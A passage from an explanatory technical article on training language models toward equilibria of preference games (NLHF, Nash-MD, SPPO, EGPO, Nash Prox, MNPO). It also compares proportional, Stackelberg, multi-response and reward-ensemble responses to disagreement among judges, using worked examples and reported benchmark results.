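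The correction for length matters because these models can favour long answers. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained for three rounds of SPPO with a General Preference Model built on Gemma-2B had a plain AlpacaEval win rate of 45.6%, compared with 42.1% using a Bradley–Terry model. But its answers also became longer, and its length-controlled win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% using Bradley–Terry.

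### Better predictions, but not necessarily from cycles

RewardBench tests a preference model more directly than a win rate after training does, because it measures how often the model ranks the better of two unseen responses higher. Zhang and colleagues reported 82.3% for the General Preference Model on Gemma-2B and 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. But when Huang and colleagues retrained both, the General Preference Model reached 81.0% and Bradley–Terry 79.8%, so most of the original gap probably came from a weak Bradley–Terry baseline.

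The next table gives the scores from the retrained models. For the General Preference Model and HRC, it shows the better of two sizes. RewardBench 2 is harder because most of it requires picking the best of four responses.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
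| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

HRC's advantage over Bradley–Terry is between 0.9 and 2.4 points, and some of this may be chance. When Huang and colleagues removed the requirement that vectors have length 1 from the larger HRC model on Llama, its RewardBench 2 score rose from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is higher than every score in the bottom row. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also highlights HRC's results on prompts with several equally valid answers, where it led Bradley–Terry by 2 points with Gemma and 1 with Llama. The percentages fit a set of 102 prompts, so these leads amount to two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama.

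These benchmarks can't establish that cycles are responsible. A single pair of responses can't form a cycle, and neither can one correct answer that beats three wrong ones. The extra dimensions may instead give the network more ways to express quality. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own model. The cyclic part favours no response overall only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained HRC model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single vector. As they acknowledge, the cyclic part therefore also acted as a second score.

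A fairer test would use held-out votes from many people, including some on responses for which majority preferences are known to cycle. It would also need a control model that has as many parameters as HRC but produces a single score. If the control improved as much as HRC, the gain would come from capacity.

One DSPPO experiment comes close to testing the cyclic part directly. With λ = 2, the cyclic part's weight is negative in all three rounds, so training pushes the policy against the cyclic preferences. With the Llama preference model, the policy still reached 40.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.6% when both parts had their normal weight throughout. The extra weight on the scores may have compensated for the reversal, but if cycles had been important to the result, reversing them should have lowered it more.

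## Training a language model toward the equilibrium

Since nobody can list everything a language model might write, developers approach the equilibrium gradually. They start from an existing policy, then repeatedly sample responses, compare them and adjust the policy. Simple versions of this procedure can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Researchers have proposed several remedies since 2023. The resulting models tend to beat their baselines by a few points, but nobody has shown that cycles in human preferences explain those gains.

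### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues give both players the KL penalty from RLHF. If the first player uses policy π and the second uses π′, the first player's payoff is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π′‖μ).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The objective penalizes each player for moving away from the reference policy, μ, and rewards it when the opponent moves away.

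In equilibrium both players use the same policy, π*, which satisfies

π*(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*) / τ) / Z.

This is the RLHF formula with one change. The win rate of y against π* itself replaces the reward.

Only one policy satisfies the formula. Suppose that π and ρ both do. Take the logarithm of each formula, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The result is

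τ · [KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)] = P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ).

The right-hand side is 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0. A KL divergence is zero only between identical policies, so π and ρ must be the same. Without a penalty, τ is zero and the argument fails, which is why tied responses can produce many maximal lotteries.

A drawback of the penalty is that a Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability. In the earlier example with five judges and three colours, blue is the Condorcet winner. The table shows the equilibrium when the reference policy picks each colour a third of the time.

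| τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.02 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

When τ is above about 0.43, red is more likely than blue. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference policy, so the winning response is the one with the highest average win rate against responses sampled from the reference policy, which makes it the Borda winner for that pool.

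The 50% guarantee also now holds only after counting the penalties. A rival policy can win more than half of the actual comparisons by moving further from μ, but its win rate can exceed 50% by at most τ times the extra divergence. At τ = 0.1, a policy that always gives blue beats the equilibrium policy 53.6% of the time.

When responses are long, the penalised equilibrium may almost never produce the Condorcet winner. Suppose one answer wins 60% of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. At τ = 0.008, a value that Munos and colleagues used, the penalised equilibrium makes that answer about 270,000 times more likely, relative to one that wins half its comparisons, than it was before training. But a language model spreads its probability over so many wordings that a specific long answer can start out with a probability far below 1 in 270,000. That answer may still never appear, and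 a developer can at best hope that similar answers become more common.

### Why self-play goes in circles

In self-play, a policy improves by competing with a copy of itself. With Condorcet's three equal groups, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Without a penalty, the best policy against one that always gives A is one that always gives C. The best policy against that always gives B, and the best policy against that always gives A again. Each policy loses two-thirds of its comparisons to the next, but the average of any three consecutive policies gives each response a third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

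Smaller steps don't remove the problem. Suppose the policy changes gradually, by the rule

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The table follows this rule with η = 3.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| 16 | 20% | 62% | 19% |
| 24 | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| Average of the first 24 policies | 33% | 36% | 31% |

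When A is common, C wins often and becomes more common. B then does well against C, and A against B. The policy completes a cycle in about 24 rounds, and its swings grow because every step slightly overshoots.

The average policy does much better. Each round changes the logarithm of A's odds against C by η times the difference between their win rates, and the same holds for every other pair. After a full lap the odds are roughly back where they began, so these differences sum to roughly zero. A, B and C therefore do about equally well against the average policy over that lap. A policy is a maximal lottery if all responses do equally well against it. With suitably small steps, the average policy's worst loss to any rival shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

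To use the average with language models, however, developers would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each response, or train a new model to imitate the whole collection. Averaging the models' weights takes little compute, but it does not average the probabilities they assign to responses.

The KL penalty helps by pulling the policy back toward μ in every round. In the example, with a uniform μ and τ = 0.05, the same steps would bring a policy already near the equilibrium about 10% closer each round. With τ = 0.01, the pull would be too weak to stop the policy from spiraling outward unless the steps were smaller.

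### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD to make the last policy converge, so that developers need no average. "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that here work by multiplying probabilities. Each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Measure how often each response beats the mixture, P(y ≻ m_t).
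3. Reweight the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

Nash-MD and ordinary self-play with a penalty both start their updates from the mixture m_t. Ordinary self-play measures win rates against π_t, while Nash-MD measures them against m_t.

Here is one round for the three-way cycle, starting from the same policy as before, with η = 3, τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
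| Current policy | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Mixture | 44.8% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Win rate against the mixture | 50.0% | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| Next policy | 44.7% | 25.3% | 30.0% |

The mixing step removes some of A's excess probability, and the reweighting step then favours C, which beats A. After ten rounds, each response's probability is within about one percentage point of a third. Self-play with the same penalty would also settle in this easy case. With τ = 0.01, both methods would overshoot at this step size.

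The convergence theorem therefore uses steps that shrink. If the step in round t is η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), then after T rounds

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The proof shows that each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ and adds an error of at most 2η². With a fixed step size, a distance of up to 2η/τ can remain, but shrinking the step size over the rounds eliminates it. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. For self-play with the same penalty, the known convergence speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model.

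But the bound is loose when τ is small. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 rounds, it guarantees only that the divergence is below 12.5. In an example with three responses and a uniform starting policy, the divergence starts at 1.1 or less.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every response separately. For neural networks, Munos and colleagues developed a version that samples one response from the current policy and another from the mixture, compares them using the preference model, and takes one gradient step. Mixing whole responses would require a sum over all possible responses, so this version mixes the current and reference policies' probabilities for each next token (a word or word fragment), which produces a somewhat different mixture. The version also sets the reference policy's share of the mixture independently of η and τ. The convergence proof doesn't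 cover any of these changes.

### The first comparison with RLHF

In work first released in 2023, Munos and colleagues tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with held-out human judgements about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%. They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps, varying the opponent, and compared them with an RLHF policy. A much larger Google model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison.

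| Reference policy's share of the opponent | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% |

Training works badly when the opponent is mostly the reference policy, probably because the trained policy learns to beat one weak opponent and exploits the preference model's errors. The best setting, a 12.5% share of the reference policy, did almost ten points better against RLHF than an even split. Between 12.5% and 50%, the results rise and fall by more than the sampling error of about 2.3 points, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of that gap.

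Munos and colleagues said they were not claiming that either approach was better. They noted that the two methods learned from different kinds of models, whose quality also affects the result, and that a proper comparison would need larger experiments.

The results also contain no cycle at the top. The policy with the 12.5% opponent beat all 13 other models, and its narrowest win was 53.0%. Lower down, RLHF beat self-play (51.1%), self-play beat a policy with averaged weights (51.2%), and that policy beat RLHF (51.0%), but all three results were within the sampling error of a tie.

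### Later algorithms

Most later methods keep the same game but change how the policy learns from it. Swamy and colleagues' method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), draws several responses from the current policy, compares them in pairs and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. Developers can then train the policy on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. The guarantee of approaching the equilibrium applies to the average of the policies produced during training, not to the last one.

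Other methods replace reinforcement learning with a direct loss on pairs of responses. The gradual self-play rule above implies that

log[π_{t+1}(y) / π_{t+1}(y′)] − log[π_t(y) / π_t(y′)] = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

The rescaling constant, which depends on every possible response, has cancelled out, so a developer can sample two responses, compute both sides of the equation and train the next policy to reduce the squared difference. SPPO, the self-play method used in the HRC experiments, fits each response's log ratio to its estimated win rate against the current policy. INPO adds a pull toward the reference policy and needs only one verdict per pair, because the errors in single verdicts average out.

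These losses resemble direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) drops that assumption and uses a squared loss, but it originally compared the policy with a fixed opponent. In its online version, both responses come from the current policy, which makes it a form of self-play.

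*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) updates the policy twice in each round. The first update is a trial step that measures win rates against the current policy. The second also starts from the current policy but measures win rates against the trial policy, so it accounts for where self-play is heading. In the three-way cycle with η = 3 and no penalty, self-play near the equilibrium moves about 4% further from it each round, while EGPO moves about 4% closer.

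With exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π*‖π_0).

This bound shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T. However, the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. At τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 49 rounds to halve with three responses, and about 700,000 rounds with 50,000. Since 50,000 responses would cover little more than the choice of a single token, we can learn almost nothing about whole answers from the exponential rate. The exact algorithm also requires responses drawn uniformly from everything the model could say. Zhou and colleagues approximated this by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

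In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse self-play when a network's parameters determine the policy. They prove that the last policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, but they don't know whether this condition is necessary or only required by their proof. To avoid relying on it, they add a second penalty for moving away from a recent policy. This stabilises training, and because the recent policy is updated along the way, training can still reach the equilibrium of the original penalised game. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly updated average of the policy's weights as the recent policy.

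COMAL also solves a series of penalised games, but after each one it replaces the reference policy with the equilibrium it found. In the colour example with τ = 0.1, the first equilibrium gives blue 64% of the time. Using that equilibrium as the next reference policy raises blue to 83%, and another round raises it to 93%. The policies approach the maximal lottery because the penalty no longer ties them to the original reference policy, as it does in Nash Prox. Developers who added the penalty because they distrust their preference model far from μ may prefer Nash Prox.

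*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy against several opponents at once. Its method, MNPO, uses a weighted set of recent policies as opponents, which should make training less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them. If a policy's payoff is its average win rate against the others, the extra players don't change the symmetric equilibrium, because a policy whose opponents all use π* has the same payoff as it would against π* in the two-player game. In this form, MNPO changes only the path that training takes toward the equilibrium.

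The table compares the methods. The guarantees all assume idealised versions of the algorithms.

| Method | Opponent or anchor | Policy that converges |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Last |
| SPO, SPPO | Current policy | Average |
| INPO | Current policy, with a pull toward the reference | Last, if the policy stays near the reference |
| EGPO | Trial policy one step ahead | Last |
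| Nash Prox | Current policy, with a second, moving anchor | Last |
| COMAL | Reference policy replaced after each game | Last, with no stated speed |
| MNPO | Several recent policies | Average |

### Results since 2025

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on prompts from a safety dataset. The table gives the better of two checkpoints for each method.

| Method | Preferred to the reference policy |
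|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% |
| Nash-MD, with their new loss | 72.9% |
| Online IPO | 72.8% |
| Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) | 71.9% |
| Nash-MD, original policy-gradient version | 55.2% |

EGPO also won direct comparisons with each competing method, though only 51% to 53% of the time against MPO. The gap between the two versions of Nash-MD is larger than EGPO's lead, so implementation mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

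The judge in this experiment was the preference model that supplied the training signal. Zhou and colleagues treat it as the true preference, which is reasonable when comparing how well algorithms solve a given game. But the results can't show that people would prefer the answers, because a policy can score well by exploiting the judge's errors. The experiment also had no reward-model baseline. MPO beat Nash-MD, and both beat the reference policy, so these three policies form a consistent ranking rather than a cycle. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the preferences as non-transitive, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy.

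Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with a judge based on Gemma-2-2B, then used a separate judge, the larger Gemma-3-27B, to compare answers to new prompts. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time, with margins of error of 1.7 points. Of the two simpler methods, online DPO, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't aim for the equilibrium, beat online IPO, which does, 52.8% of the time. Nash Prox's lead over online IPO probably comes from its extra anchor, since that is the main difference between them. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing code.

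Wu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma-2-9B for three rounds. GPT-5-mini judged the answers on two benchmarks that measure win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.15% | 44.97% |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% |
| MNPO | 57.27% | 52.26% |

MNPO led on both, beating INPO by 1.2 and 4.2 points. On Arena-Hard, SPPO did worse than the untrained model, so training toward an equilibrium doesn't reliably help. GPT-5 scored 41.42% on the same benchmark, below every Gemma model in the table, which suggests that the judge's scores reflected something other than general ability.

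### What could explain the gains

Training on fresh responses can matter more than the choice of objective. A policy that keeps sampling and comparing its own answers learns from its current mistakes instead of the mistakes another model made in a fixed dataset. The RLHF baseline in the summarisation study and the baselines in the Nash Prox experiment also sampled online, so those comparisons don't confuse the effect of the objective with the effect of fresh responses. MNPO's 6.6-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is less informative about the objective than its lead over INPO, unless DPO also got three rounds of fresh responses.

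Every judge in these experiments was a language model. Using a separate judge for evaluation, as Tiapkin and colleagues did, reduces the risk of rewarding a policy for exploiting the training judge's errors, but related models can still share biases, such as favouring long answers. The choice of judge can matter a lot. In the summarisation study, the best Nash-MD policy beat RLHF 59.8% of the time according to PaLM 2, but scored 76.9% on the training objective. The second figure also includes the KL terms, so the two aren't directly comparable.

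MNPO's gains are unlikely to come from handling cyclic preferences. All the training preferences came from a single reward model, ArmoRM, and comparisons based on its scores can't form a cycle. Wu and colleagues (2026) presented MNPO as a method that aligns models better when annotators disagree, but the main training runs used ArmoRM in place of annotators. MNPO's lead over the other methods probably comes from more stable training.

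Tiapkin and colleagues ran one test in which intransitivity mattered. They built artificial games in which no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the preferences, and compared the methods over 25 random starts. Nash Prox got closest to the equilibrium, while online DPO diverged. This test and the earlier experiment in which Gemma 2 named colours show that equilibrium methods can handle cycles that researchers build in, but not that real preference data contains enough cycles to matter.

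A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a preference model on human comparisons and fit the closest Bradley–Terry scores to its predictions. They could then run the same algorithm once with the preference model and once with the scores, using the same prompts, number of samples and training steps. If human judges preferred the policy trained with the preference model, especially on prompts where majority preferences form a cycle, the gain would come from information that scores can't represent. If there were no difference, the benefit of these methods would come from better optimisation, which developers could also use with an ordinary reward model.

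### How the model is used afterwards

A policy that reaches the equilibrium keeps its guarantee only if developers sample from it as trained. Many applications use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so it discards the mixture and gives the same response every time. In the earlier example with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, the maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. If each response is a single token, greedy decoding always gives A, even though 55% of judges prefer C to A.

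Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but milder. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales, so A's share rises to 60%, C's falls to 38% and B's to 2%. A policy that always gives C would then win against it 52% of the time. When there is a clear Condorcet winner and the KL penalty is weak, this does little harm, because the equilibrium policy nearly always gives that response anyway. The harm occurs when preferences form a cycle, which is where the game was supposed to improve on a single score.

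## Other responses to disagreement

An equilibrium policy is hard to beat, but it need not represent the people whose comparisons produced it. Suppose 51% of judges prefer response y to response y′, and 49% prefer y′ to y. The maximal lottery and RLHF without a KL penalty both always give y. If 2% of judges switch from y to y′, both always give y′. With a KL penalty, the policy mixes the two responses, but the proportions depend on the reference policy. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives y 52.5% of the time if the reference policy splits evenly, and 91% of the time if the reference policy gives y 90% of the time.

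Several proposals try to do more for the 49%. Developers could give them their preferred response some of the time, offer a second attempt, show several responses at once, or find out who they are.

### Giving each group its share

One remedy is to draw a judge at random and give that judge's favourite response, a rule social choice theorists call random dictatorship. It would give y 51% of the time and y′ 49% of the time. But in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare two populations to prove that no method can carry out this rule using only pairwise preference probabilities.

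| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B, a third each | A-B-C, two-thirds; C-B-A, one third |
| Share whose favourite is A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. The two populations therefore produce identical comparison data even though their favourites differ.

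The data does limit how large each group can be. People whose favourite is yᵢ prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population, wᵢ, can't exceed yᵢ's worst result:

bᵢ = the smallest value of P(yᵢ ≻ y) over all other responses y.

Kim and colleagues propose giving each response a probability proportional to this bound, π(yᵢ) = bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ. In the two populations above, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the policy gives A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. These probabilities match neither population's shares, but in both populations the probability of each group's favourite is at least three-quarters of the group's share. In general, the ratio π(yᵢ)/wᵢ is at least 1/Σⱼ bⱼ, which developers can calculate from the comparisons.

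The next table applies three rules to two earlier examples: the five judges choosing a colour, and the cycle with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%.

| | Share whose favourite it is | Highest Borda score | Maximal lottery | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | 40%, 60%, 0% | always red | always blue | 40%, 60%, 0% |
| A, B, C | 45%, 30%, 25% | always A | 50%, 10%, 40% | 45%, 30%, 25% |

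The proportional rule recovers the groups exactly in both cases. In the cycle, each response loses to one other response, and only the judges who rank it first prefer it to that response.

The guarantee can weaken as the number of responses, M, grows. Suppose the judges split evenly on every pair. The responses then look the same in the data, so the rule gives all M of them equally often. But half the judges might rank the same response first while the other half rank it last. That response then appears 1/M of the time instead of half the time, a ratio of 2/M. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee a higher ratio for every population. Their rule always achieves at least 2/M because the bounds never add up to more than M/2. If one response has a bound above 1/2, every other bound is below 1/2 by at least as much.

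### Axioms, experiments and costs

Kim and colleagues add two requirements to the usual axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires that every group's favourite get a probability of at least some fraction of the group's share. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under their rule, a group with share w can't push its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, so a group of 30% can't push it above 65%. The rule is also monotonic, so a response never loses probability by gaining support, as it can under the maximal lottery.

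The maximal lottery offers no such protection against groups. Suppose 34.3% of judges like y₁ best, 32.3% like y₂ best and 33.3% like y₃ best, and each group splits evenly over the other two responses. Then y₁ is narrowly the Condorcet winner, and the lottery always picks it. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer y₂ to y₁, this creates a cycle, and the lottery picks their favourite, y₃, 94% of the time. The earlier result by Brandl and colleagues shows only that no judge acting alone can manipulate the lottery when there is a strict Condorcet winner.

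In exchange, developers can no longer be sure of choosing the Condorcet winner. The 51–49 example shows that no rule can always choose that winner and also give every group a share, since choosing y every time leaves the 49% with nothing. Developers also lose the 50% guarantee, because a policy that always gives blue beats the proportional mixture of colours 54% of the time.

Developers can choose a compromise by multiplying each bᵢ by exp(s · bᵢ) before rescaling. Setting s = 0 gives the original rule. As s grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the 51–49 example, y gets 56% of the probability at s = 10 and 88% at s = 100.

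Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often each policy's choice beat a randomly drawn film. They also divided the probability that the policy chose each group's favourite film by that group's share of the people, and recorded the lowest ratio. RLHF won 78% of the time and NLHF 77%, both with a lowest ratio of zero. The proportional rule won 60% of the time, with a lowest ratio of 0.49. RLHF was bound to do well on win rate, because a win rate against random films is a Borda score.

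The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated judges. The lowest ratio was 0.09, although the exact rule guarantees at least 0.2 with ten answers. In simulated populations split 80–20 over the expertise or style they wanted, the lowest ratios were 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for DPO. GPT-4.1 classified the answers by group, which added noise to these figures.

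A more basic problem is that the method matches the population's proportions without matching responses to people. In the 51–49 example, a user gets the response they prefer 50.02% of the time under the proportional policy and 51% of the time under the policy that always gives y. With an 80–20 split, the figures are 68% and 80%. The 20% sometimes get their response, but the 80% lose more in total than the 20% gain. A mixture may still be fairer, and it still produces minority responses, but it doesn't satisfy more users.

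Copies also distort the shares. If we add nine exact copies of y and judges are indifferent between them, each of the ten versions has a bound of 0.5, and their combined probability is 91%, up from 51% for y alone. Adding exact copies doesn't change an answer's total probability under the maximal lottery. For a model that can phrase one answer in many ways, this is a serious disadvantage compared with the maximal lottery.

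The proportional rule is designed for cycles that come from pooling people with different rankings. If one person chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, the upper bounds on the three groups' shares would be 0.1 each. These add up to only 0.3, which is impossible if the choices come from rankings, because the shares must add up to 1. For three responses in a cycle, this check is the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used. The formula would still give each response a third, even though there would be no groups for those shares to represent.

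### A leader and a follower

Another approach is to train the model to make a second attempt. Pásztor and colleagues proposed Stackelberg learning from human feedback, in which a leader answers the prompt and a follower reads that answer and tries to write a better one. The leader's payoff is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers its answer to the follower's, so training favors answers that are hard to improve on. The method is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

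In the cycle with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, and no KL penalty, the follower picks whichever response does best against the leader's.

| Leader's answer | Follower's reply | Judges who still prefer the leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 45% |
| B | A | 30% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader therefore always gives A. Randomising would not help, because the follower sees the answer before replying. The last column contains the bounds bᵢ from the proportional rule, so the leader picks the same response that rule picks when s is very large.

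The gain comes when a user rejects the first answer and asks for another. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and the user wants their favourite. Two independent draws from the maximal lottery include it 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The follower moves around the cycle without repeating an answer, so its chances of including the favourite are 67% after two answers and 100% after three. Some of this advantage comes from not repeating answers, since a system that drew from the lottery but skipped responses it had already shown would reach the same figures.

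The follower also isn't trained to find the user's favourite. With the unequal groups, it follows A with C because 55% of all judges prefer C to A, including those for whom C is only a second choice. After these two answers, 70% of users have seen their favourite. Following A with B would raise this to 75%, because more users like B best than C.

Pásztor and colleagues train one network as both leader and follower, and let the follower learn faster. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using a preference model based on 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The table shows how often that preference model favoured the leader's and the follower's answers.

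| Opponent | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| RLHF | 61.3% | 65.6% |
| Nash-MD | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Leader | – | 60.5% |

The follower has an advantage in this comparison because it gets to read and revise a complete answer. A fairer test is to ask the other models to revise their own answers. The original model's revisions beat its first answers 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the Nash-MD model and 40% for the RLHF model. The Stackelberg follower also improved the other models' answers, and its revisions beat the Nash-MD model's answers 60% of the time. Training a model to revise therefore seems to help, though the judge was the same preference model that guided the training.

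Pásztor and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0. With the correction for length, the follower scored 44.6%, the leader 35.0%, and a DPO model with the same starting point 33.4%. Without the correction, DPO scored higher than the follower, 40.2% to 34.5%. The follower was also worse than the leader on a benchmark for following precise instructions, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 71.7%.

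Stackelberg learning is most useful when a group's preferences cycle and a single user can keep asking for another answer. It doesn't help the 49% in the opening example. The leader gives y, and the follower's best reply is to repeat y, because a copy of y would win 50% of the time and y′ only 49%. A minority gets a second option only if the majorities form a cycle. If the user's own preferences cycle, as Ann's did in the money pump, the follower can keep offering answers the user prefers to the last one until it returns to the first.

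### Several responses at once

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose drawing k responses from the model and letting the user choose. They prove that a suitable policy exists for every k, such that a randomly drawn user finds at least one of the k responses as good as any single response from a rival policy with probability at least

k / (k + 1).

This is 50% for one response, 67% for two, 75% for three and 90% for nine. As k grows, it approaches 100%, which Cai and Zheng call asymptotic universal alignment.

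The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player draws one response and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it to all k others. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same policy, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can do better by switching policies. A response drawn from any other policy therefore beats all k draws from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. With k = 1, this is the ordinary NLHF game.

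If a policy shows k responses, it cannot guarantee a probability above k/(k + 1) that a user prefers at least one of them to any given alternative. Suppose there are a huge number of responses and all rankings are equally common. Whichever k responses the model shows, a user ranks a given other response above all of them with probability 1/(k + 1).

Drawing repeatedly from an NLHF policy can fall far short of this rate. In the 51–49 example, a hundred draws all give y, and a rival that always gives y′ still wins 49% of the time. The equilibrium for k = 2 gives y 50.5% of the time. Two draws then lose to y′ only if both are y and the user prefers y′, which happens 12.5% of the time.

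In the cycle of 45%, 30% and 25%, the best mixture of responses depends on how many the user will see. The maximal lottery, which gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, suits a user who sees one response. But because it rarely gives B, a rival that always gives B beats both of two draws from the lottery 31.5% of the time. The equilibrium for two draws (k = 2) gives A about 41% of the time, B 31% and C 28%, which is already close to the groups' shares. No rival response beats both draws from this equilibrium more than about 18% of the time.

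A model that wrote its responses together could do better still in the 51–49 example by always showing both y and y′. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because existing models can produce them in parallel, and because the number of possible sets of k responses grows exponentially with k. The worst-case guarantee is the same either way. A policy trained for k draws keeps this guarantee if the user sees more than k, and guarantees ℓ/(k + 1) if the user sees a smaller number, ℓ.

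Cai and Zheng haven't tested any of this on language models. They have no general proof that the latest policy in self-play converges when the game has more than two players. Their guarantee for ordinary self-play requires storing past policies, picking one at random and taking all k draws from it. They show that developers can recast the problem as a two-player game in which the model draws k responses and its opponent draws one. COMAL's latest policy converges in that game, but they don't state how fast.

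This approach deals with a cycle in a group's preferences by letting each user choose separately, so the group doesn't have to decide. But it assumes that every user can identify a best response in the set, and someone with cyclic preferences, like Ann, may not have one. A bigger difficulty is that few people want to read nine answers to find the one they like. If another model chooses for them, it has to predict their preferences, which was the original problem. Also, when a model sends an email or edits a file, only one version can take effect.

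### A set of reward functions

A developer can also keep scores without requiring one set to represent everyone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function with an ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and y′, the share of its reward functions that score y above y′ equals the share of people who prefer y to y′.

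Three equally weighted functions are enough for Condorcet's equal groups.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second function | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third function | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three functions score A above B, two score B above C, and two score C above A. Together they reproduce the cycle, although each function alone ranks the options without one. Developers can train a separate policy on each function, so that each policy has a coherent viewpoint. A preference model could also give the right share of preferences for each pair, but it wouldn't separate the viewpoints behind them.

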